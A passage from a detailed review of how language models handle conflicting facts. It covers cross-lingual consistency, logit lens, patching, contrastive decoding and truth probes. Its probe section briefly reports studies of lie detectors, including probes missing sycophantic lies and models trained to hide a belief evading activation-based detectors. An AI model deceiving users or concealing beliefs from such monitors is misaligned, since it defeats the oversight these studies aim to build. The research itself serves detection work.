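- Direct consistency optimisation trains it to spread its probability across the possible answers in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages.
- Reinforcement learning has the model answer in all 12 languages. It earns 1 point for each correct answer, loses half a point for anything not among the options, and gains an extra point if all 12 answers are correct.

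The team also tested whether the gains carried over to KLAR, a question set by Wang and colleagues that requires a model to write the answers itself. Some KLAR languages were not in the training. The table gives starting scores in per cent and changes in percentage points, with OLMo-2 first and Qwen2.5 second. The first column covers the nine languages with the most training text.

| | PolyFact accuracy | Right in all 12 languages | Written answers, trained languages | Written answers, new languages |
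|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.7 / 54.2 | 1.7 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 47.7 | 13.3 / 35.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 / +6.9 | +0.1 / +3.4 | +1.3 / +2.8 | −0.3 / +4.1 |
| Direct consistency optimisation | +0.9 / +5.2 | +4.7 / +6.5 | +6.3 / −0.6 | +4.0 / +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +2.9 | +2.6 / +1.6 | +11.8 / +5.6 | +8.9 / +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | +2.7 / +5.2 | +0.2 / +2.4 | +8.4 / +9.4 | +5.9 / +8.2 |

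Supervised fine-tuning gave the largest gains on the multiple-choice questions, but little of that carried over to written answers. Direct consistency optimisation improved consistency most, but did not improve Qwen2.5's written answers. It also increased the share of facts on which OLMo-2 was consistently wrong in all 12 languages, from 1.5% to 4.1%, which removed some disagreements that could have exposed an error. The gains that carried over best to written answers came from reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5 and from CM-Align in OLMo-2, where English was a better guide.

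Even after the best of these methods, fewer than 12% of facts were right in all 12 languages. All four methods also lowered Qwen2.5's scores on a harder general knowledge test by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Before any of these methods were applied, further training on translated talks had reduced accuracy on written answers by 7.5 points in OLMo-2 and 8.8 in Qwen2.5. The KLAR scores are approximate, because Manev found wrong answers and translation errors in that dataset and had to correct them before using it.

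### Steering a model while it answers

Steering changes a model's activations while it answers, without changing its parameters. Lu and colleagues calculated the average difference between Llama-3.2-3B's activations when it translated a word and when it recalled a fact, then added that difference at layer 21. When the model had found the right English answer internally, this raised how often it gave the right answer in the target language from 39.6% to 67.7%. Combined with a second adjustment that strengthened retrieval, it raised accuracy by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

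Wang and colleagues replaced Llama 2's last layers with a simple linear calculation fitted to correct answers, which raised accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. Where this method corrected an answer, the model already had the information it needed. Its answers had differed between languages because it didn't reliably use one stored fact, not because it had stored conflicting facts.

Manev steered Gemma 3 12B for a different purpose, to make it answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was to tell the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country in question. This brought its answers closer to the target language's in eight of nine comparisons and barely affected its answers about ordinary facts. Adjusting the activations also brought the answers closer in eight of nine, but one Bulgarian setting made them worse for 182 ordinary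 subjects and better for 36. Training small add-on modules on preferred answers brought the model's answers closer in all nine comparisons, with little effect on those about ordinary facts.

Manev measured how closely the answers matched those in another language, so the results don't show that the answers became more accurate. The instruction also changes the question from what is true to what a typical German or Bulgarian would consider true. On questions about customs, such as when people eat dinner, the instruction raised the share of answers that fitted the target country from 33% to 86%. That helps a user who wants to know about local customs, but the instruction is a poor way to resolve conflicting answers about a fact such as a date of birth.

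### Should users trust the English answer?

In CLEAR, all six models scored highest in English on both sets of questions. But Zhao and colleagues translated those questions from English benchmarks, which favour subjects that English sources cover well. Preferring the English answer is a less reliable rule for local facts. *Large Reasoning Models* gives the example of an English question about a Serbian monastery.

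The regression in that paper gives a rough idea of when to ask in the source language instead. Accuracy was 12–13 points higher when the question and the source shared a script, and each extra point on a reading test in the question's language was associated with about one more point of accuracy. For a fact recorded in Hindi, asking in English should therefore work better only if the model's reading score is more than about 12–14 points lower in Hindi than in English. Spanish shares a script with English, so for a fact recorded in Spanish, asking in English should work better if the model's reading score is higher in English by any amount. These estimates are averages from correlations, so they won't hold for every fact.

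Translating a question into English before answering it has mixed results. Piratla and colleagues scored models on how often they were right in both the source language and another language. Translating first raised the score from 23.7 to 36.2 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 51.3 to 54.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but slightly lowered it for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues found that translating questions into English and the answers back cut Llama 2's accuracy from 71.5% to 53.9%. Translation software errors could account for much of that loss, so the result is weak evidence about what the model knows in English.

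Putting several languages in one prompt worked more reliably. When Piratla and colleagues added five translations of each question, all five models improved, and GPT-5's score rose from 50.9 to 54.8. The translations came with the dataset, but an ordinary user would have to produce them and might get an obscure name wrong.

Agreement between languages is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. If a model retrieves one answer in its middle layers and converts it into 12 languages, any mistake in that answer will appear in all 12.

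## Competing facts inside the network

Comparing a model's answers across wordings and languages can suggest that it has stored two versions of a fact, but doesn't show how it comes to give one instead of the other. To study that, researchers read and alter the model's activations while it answers. The most direct study of internal conflict, by Pham and colleagues, uses two standard techniques, the logit lens and activation patching.

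### The logit lens

A model normally converts activations into token scores only once, after the last layer, by multiplying them by a fixed grid of numbers called the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer:

logits at layer ℓ = W × h(ℓ)

Here W is the unembedding matrix and h(ℓ) is the activations after layer ℓ, which are usually rescaled first. The result ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The natural next token is C, and the lens may show it entering the top 20 at layer 6 and reaching first place at the final layer.

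The logit lens assumes that the middle layers encode information in the format that the output step uses. This is only roughly true, and least true in the early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives certain tokens too much probability until the very end of the network. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, fits a correction for each layer so that the reading closely matches the model's final prediction. But because the correction is trained to predict the final answer, it can skip the steps that lead to it.

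Neither lens shows that the model uses the information a researcher can decode, because later layers may ignore or overwrite it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that the lenses can also miss information the model does rely on, since it may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer by overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

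Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then replaces one layer's output with the saved version while running the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that layer's output can determine which city the model names. A complementary test, ablation, removes a component's output to see whether the answer changes.

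A patch can fail because another component does the same job, and it can mislead if the saved activations don't fit the new prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends looking for three results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Planting a contradiction

Pham and colleagues wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, naming the universities and companies with random letters so that the models could not have seen the names before. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changed either the university or the company. Niels Cavalli, for instance, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other.

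The researchers trained two copies of each model, one on all 3,000 biographies and one without the 1,000 contradictory additions. The models were GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, which have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers prompted the copies trained on all 3,000 with the start of a biography, each gave the second version of the fact for about half of the 1,000 people.

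The team then used the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the clean copy but rose towards 1 (an even split, if the unit is bits) in the conflicted copy. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

Pham and colleagues infer that the model selects an answer early and that the conflicting fact affects its computation only in the last few layers. A model trained equally often on two universities should end up uncertain between them, but it is surprising that the uncertainty appears so late. However, entropy doesn't show which token is most probable, so the low values before layer 40 don't prove that the model had selected one of the two universities. The layers that most raised the probability of the two names began around layer 21, so both facts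 may have been active well before the entropy showed a conflict.

### How often patching changed the answer

To test which components mattered, the team took the cases where the conflicted copy gave the second version of a fact and tried to make it give the first. They patched in activations from the clean copy, which had seen only the first version. They focused on attention, the part of each layer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has a few dozen separate attention units, called heads.

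One method patches a whole attention layer at a time. A second patches only the 30 heads that contribute most to the unwanted answer. A third, JUICE, leaves those heads unchanged and strengthens the 30 that contribute most to the wanted answer.

The team repeated these tests on real facts from DYNAMICQA, the dataset of static, changing and disputed facts. They trained the models on 2,000 of its passages, 1,000 of them conflicting, and created the conflicts by replacing an answer with the dataset's alternative. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched, with invented facts first and real facts second.

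| | Best single layer | 30 heads patched | 30 heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.4 / 14.1 | 68.1 / 47.8 | 96.0 / 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 / 42.5 | 80.5 / 52.6 | 91.5 / 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 / 30.3 | 97.8 / 61.1 | 99.4 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 / 27.4 | 92.1 / 35.4 | 83.9 / 48.3 |

The best single layer was always close to the output, such as layer 44 or 46 in GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL probably scored low in the first column because it has 1,200 heads, compared with Llama's 512, and spreads the relevant work across more of them.

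Every method worked less well on real facts. Pham and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of specialised heads. After they discarded the heads that supported both answers, an average of 7 to 14 remained for each invented fact but only 5 to 11 for each real one. Real names appear in many contexts in a model's original training text, so the same heads may help produce both answers. Strengthening only the specialised heads switched 56–87% of answers about real facts. In every model, this worked at least as well as strengthening all 30 heads.

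The tests may also have widened the gap. The team checked only the first token of the answer for invented facts but compared the whole name for real ones. The "clean" copy may not have been clean for real facts, because its original training text could have contained both versions.

### Separate circuits for each fact

If models had one general circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) for settling conflicts, the same attention heads should matter whichever facts were competing. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts, and found between 5 and 27 per model. Patching these heads switched 5% of answers about invented facts in GPT2-XL and 52% in Qwen3-4B, with the other two models in between. For real facts, it switched 3–29% of answers, depending on the model.

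They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts, and that the answer depends on which circuit the prompt activates more strongly. This would help explain why rewording a question can change the answer. Ablation gives this idea some support. When the team removed only the heads specialised for the unwanted answer, the model switched to the other answer in 67–99% of the invented cases, even though they had done nothing to strengthen that answer.

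The evidence against a general circuit is weaker. The search found only five shared heads in GPT2-XL, so patching them was unlikely to change much. The 52% effect in Qwen3-4B is sizeable. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a better search could find shared structure.

These interventions also covered only attention heads. Each layer has a second main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activations separately. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier patching experiments that identified MLPs in the middle layers as the main place where GPT models store and retrieve facts. The heads near the output might therefore carry competing names from a shared store rather than belong to fully separate circuits.

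It is also unclear how far the findings apply to conflicts that models pick up naturally. GPT2-XL made 40 training passes over the biographies, and both versions of each fact appeared equally often. On the web, one version usually appears more often, and the documents may explain why the versions differ. The experiments also tested very short completions, such as the name after "University of". A model writing a full paragraph could mention both universities, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

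### Contrasting early and late layers

If facts reach the output late, comparing an early layer with the last one might bring them out. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, built a method of choosing tokens on this idea. It scores each candidate token x as

score(x) = log p_last(x) − log p_early(x)

where the two probabilities come from applying the output step to the last layer and to an earlier one. For each new token, the method searches a preset range of layers and picks the one whose distribution is furthest from the last layer's, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It considers only tokens that have at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer. Without this rule, an absurd token could win because its probability had risen from almost nothing to slightly more.

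The paper illustrates the idea with Seattle and Olympia, the capital of Washington State. Seattle is a plausible answer at every layer, while Olympia gains probability in the later ones. Suppose the early layer gives Seattle 45% and Olympia 4%, and the last layer gives them 50% and 40%. Ordinary decoding favours Seattle. But Olympia's probability has grown by a factor of 10 and Seattle's by only 1.1, so DoLa gives Olympia about 90%.

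Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 12–17 percentage points, but better recall can't explain all of this gain. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%. The benchmark counts a refusal as true but uninformative, so the model gained partly by attempting questions it had previously declined.

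*PruneCD* (2025) reports that DoLa often picks the earliest layer available, whose prediction is too uninformative for a useful contrast. PruneCD instead compares the full model with a version that has had some layers removed. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) still compares layers but uses attention to choose the early one.

Choosing a better layer won't help if the right answer can't be recovered from any layer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa removed only 27 of 324 such errors when it had to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. In a separate analysis of Mistral-7B, the correct token ranked first in only about 4% of confident errors and was often below 50th place. Probes of the middle layers found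 no sign that the model had kept the correct answer there.

DoLa also assumes that later layers are more factual, which isn't always true. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds that models counting the characters in a word can encode the correct count in earlier layers and then lower its probability in the last ones. DoLa rewards tokens that gain probability late, so it would probably make that error worse. In a conflict like Niels Cavalli's, both universities may gain probability late, and contrasting the layers then gives no reason to prefer the true one.

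### Rival belief or unfinished computation

When the lens shows a different answer halfway through a model, that answer is often a default that later layers replace, so it does not necessarily mean that the model believes one thing and says another. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on four models, including GPT2-XL and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early top tokens.

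When judging the sentiment of a text, the same model on average favoured "positive" until the last layer. Someone who looked at only one negative film review might have mistaken this for a hidden opinion of the film.

A middle-layer answer can also be a step towards the final one rather than a competing belief about the result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at one layer affect the words a model is likely to produce later, averaged over many prompts. While Claude Opus 4.5 was calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the final answer, 49.

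Anthropic's researchers tested whether models use intermediate concepts to reach an answer by swapping those concepts for others. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, they replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", and its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept also worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is good evidence that the model computed the answer from the concept.

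*Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports that in models trained to be helpful and safe, the middle layers briefly preferred the wrong answer before the late layers corrected it. When the researchers transplanted the middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt, the model produced the wrong answer. The size of the temporary error also predicted which questions the model would get wrong after the researchers removed or compressed some of its layers. So the wrong preference could affect behaviour, but it might have been a default that the late layers normally correct rather than a false fact stored alongside the true one.

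Several tests would help to tell a rival fact from an unfinished computation:

- Ask about other subjects. If the same middle-layer answer appears for all of them, it is probably a default.
- Replace the middle-layer answer with another. If the final answer changes to something that follows from the replacement, as with the spider and the ant, the original was a step.
- Sample answers to several paraphrases, as for any suspected conflict. A rival fact will often, though not always, appear as a final answer.
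- Train a copy of the model without the text that states the rival fact. If the middle-layer answer disappears, the model learned it from that text.

The last test is the most direct, but it requires control over the training data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Pham and colleagues had that control. Their two copies of GPT2-XL had almost the same entropy until layer 40, so an entropy reading from layer 30 would not have shown the conflict.

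## When internal signals and the spoken answer disagree

The logit lens shows only which words a layer favours. To find out whether a layer carries other information, such as whether a statement is true, researchers train a probe. When the probe marks an answer as false and the model gives it anyway, the model sometimes does know that the answer is false. But a probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows.

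### How researchers train a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual method. They collect statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer they save the activations for the final token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

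p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

Here w is the list of weights and μ is the average of h over the training statements. Training adjusts only w, not the model. The researchers then test the probe on new statements.

Probe studies usually report an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The AUROC depends only on this ranking, so the choice of cutoff between "true" and "false" doesn't affect it.

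In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. They had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. For arithmetic and statements that required counting, probes could detect truth only in later layers.

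The wording of the statements doesn't explain these results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict truth from wording alone and did little better than chance on most of the standard datasets. Still, probes don't always work on new statements. A Llama-2-13B probe trained on claims that one number is larger than another classified only 7% of "smaller than" claims correctly.

It is also unclear whose idea of the truth a probe tracks. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the eight probes they tested could not reliably separate true answers from false ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on other kinds of true and false statement missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on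 every kind at once largely solved that problem. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to hide a belief that also appeared in their written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

### Information the model may not use

Barez and colleagues point out that even an accurate probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property. As with the lenses, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

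In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B when the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. They split the activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns. They ranked the features by their influence on the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features ranked in the top 200 on both lists.

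Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The changes did not make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

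A model can also fail to act on a signal that a probe detects perfectly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model invented an answer about 70% of the time, even though a probe separated these questions from ones about real things without error from layer 5 onwards. Pushing the activations along the direction that separated the two groups made the model invent answers more often. Pushing them along a direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" reduced the rate to about 40%.

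### An early attempt to classify the disagreements

In 2023, several researchers described mismatches between probes and answers as a kind of lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that description fitted two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In one example, the question was "Is Sting a police officer?" The model's output favoured "yes", presumably because Sting sang in a band called the Police, while the probe favoured "no".

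They distinguished three kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answer does better on others. In "deception", the probe is confidently right while the answer is confidently wrong. They put "deception" in quotation marks because deceiving people requires some grasp of what those people believe, which these models didn't show.

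The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of two-option questions, with GPT-2 XL first and GPT-J second. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions based on web searches, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has crowdsourced true and false claims.

| | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 / 61.8 | 62.9 / 62.5 | no gain / 62.7 |
| SciQ | 76.1 / 84.1 | 78.8 / 88.6 | 79.7 / 90.5 |
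| CREAK | 51.1 / 50.4 | 63.5 / 71.0 | no gain / 71.3 |

The combined score is a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 separate questions. It beat the probe alone in four of the six cases, by up to 1.9 percentage points. This suggests that the answer contains some information the probe misses, because adding a distorted copy of what the probe reads shouldn't have helped.

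Liu and colleagues concluded that most mismatches were not lies, because either the probe or the answer usually had low confidence. On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors.

The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. After the team trained GPT-2 XL on the same kind of questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Newer comparisons have the same imbalance. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could identify what kind of outside help a request needed with 92–95% accuracy, while the models did much worse when asked directly. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, and the models were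 given four examples.

### The case for hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make a stronger case that models know more than they express. They measure knowledge by ranking. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, score every answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

They calculate K with scores from a probe and with scores from the model's outputs. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than any of the output scores, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

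One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, so there were eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the model's probabilities put the correct answer first in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

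The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with the probe than with the best output score, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% in Llama-3-8B to 57% in Gemma-2-9B. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

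This knowledge was hard to use. Picking the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Such facts may be recoverable without a probe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked about it in reverse. A model might correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

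GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them when answering immediately. Some of the facts counted as stored may have been guesses, since the passage leading up to a fact can narrow down the answer. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed when answering immediately. Calderon and colleagues suggest that "hidden" knowledge may just be knowledge that the right prompt would bring out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that reasoning helps models, especially weaker ones, produce facts they otherwise wouldn't.

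### When the threshold is in the wrong place

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of this knowledge is already in the model's output scores, so it isn't hidden. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. A probe of the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument that weren't in the probe's training data.

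The researchers then looked at the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A model that always picks the more likely answer will output YES whenever the margin is above 0. The margin was above 0 on every item, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2. The model answers YES to both, but answering YES only when the margin is at least 3 would get both right.

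Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose this threshold using other forms of argument, not the items they scored. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well, but that requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to 81%, mostly by shifting the margins until about half were below 0.

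| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in writing because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Villuri and colleagues use these measurements to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance:

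- If the margin separates right from wrong, the model is miscalibrated. They mean that its threshold is in the wrong place, whereas calibration usually means the match between confidence and accuracy. A new threshold or a better prompt can fix it.
- If the probe separates right from wrong but the margin doesn't, the verdict is concealed. Recovering it requires access to the activations.
- If neither does, the verdict is absent, or at least no simple probe can find it.

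The verdict was absent when the 0.6B model had to work out where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. With two or three moves, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so part of the verdict was concealed. In another test, the 4B model had to answer with the letters A and B instead of words. In one arrangement, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so its verdict was almost perfectly backwards, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

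The probe's score of 0.96 also overstates how much logical inference the small model had done. A probe of its activations still scored 0.82 when the model was given the conclusion without the premises, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question and moving a threshold doesn't change their order. Gekhman and colleagues also tested the probability of "True" when the model judged each answer, a measure similar to the margin, and the probe still did better. On the logic test, by contrast, the probe's lead over the margin shrank to 0.008 in the 8B model. The kind of question may explain the difference, because the logic items supplied everything needed to answer them, while the factual questions required recalling obscure facts.

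The threshold better explains comparisons that only count correct answers. On CREAK, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and its probe 71.0%. That gap could arise if GPT-J answered "true" to nearly everything, though Liu and colleagues didn't test for this.

When a model writes a longer answer, the text may predict whether the answer is correct as well as the activations do. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and found that ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did in the 4B model (0.95 against 0.82). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, for replies that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text. But a second language model,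 trained to read the same text, did about as well as the probe.

### A probe that caught what the model missed

A gap between a model's activations and its answers matters more in medicine than in a quiz, because missing an emergency in a patient's message can be deadly. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged that 144 of them described hazards, such as drug interactions and obstetric emergencies. The model flagged 65 of those 144 (45.1%) in its replies, while a probe of the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

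The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the two figures, but they measure different things. It is fairer to compare accuracy, which was 96% for the probe and 70% for the model. The program that graded the model's replies also undercounted the hazards the model caught, because it looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better list of phrases raised the measured share of hazards caught to 72.9%.

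The probe probably relied heavily on vocabulary and style. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients, so a probe that recognised only which texts the doctor had written would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing.

The team then tried to make the models act on the information the probes could detect. One method used a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can strengthen or weaken. The table shows the best result for each method.

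| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turning down hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Turning down random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features found by a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing layer 22 towards its average state for detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing layer 23 in the same way | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

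Turning down hazard concepts was no better than turning down random ones. The autoencoder had learned from only 62,662 tokens, so its failure is weak evidence about better autoencoders. The last two methods helped only when the push was strong. At the standard strength, both lost as many detections as they gained. The table also leaves out the harmless cases, so a push that made the model raise more alarms about everything would look like an improvement.

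Other attempts have worked better. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) narrowed the gap by adjusting activations so that the part encoding the right option lines up with the part determining the choice. Steering also helped Llama-3.2-3B express in other languages facts it had already retrieved in English. In both cases the model had a specific answer to express, whereas a reply to a patient can go wrong in many ways.

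### Recall can look like truth

Many probes may be detecting whether a model is recalling something, which is different from whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided wrong answers into two groups. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and claims that she was born in Portland, the answer has little to do with her. If it claims that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real connection, since he lived and worked there for years. (The paper makes a similar slip when it gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct statement. He taught there.)

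The researchers sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention from carrying information from the person's name to the start of the answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject. In Llama-3-8B, probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91–0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.58–0.69. For associated errors, the probability of the answer did no better than chance, at 0.49.

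Information also flowed from the name to the answer as strongly for associated errors as for correct answers. Some of this similarity comes from how the researchers chose the errors, but they found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

Training the model to decline had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama-3-8B declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been getting right. After training on associated errors, it declined to answer only 33% of the questions that led to such errors.

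Associated errors made up 16% of all errors in the study, but about 29% of errors on the subjects people read about most, which are probably also the ones they ask about most. Associated errors are also the most similar to an internal conflict. If two birth years for Frederick Douglass both appear often in a model's training data, the model is recalling something it learned whichever year it gives, so a probe that detects recall would not flag either answer as an error.

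This seems to contradict the Volvo example, in which the probe rejected "BMW" despite its strong link to "B58", but the two probes were used for different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues showed the model each candidate answer and compared answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues tried to tell from the model's state whether the answer it was giving was right. Recognising the better of two answers is probably easier.

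### When a probe should outrank the answer

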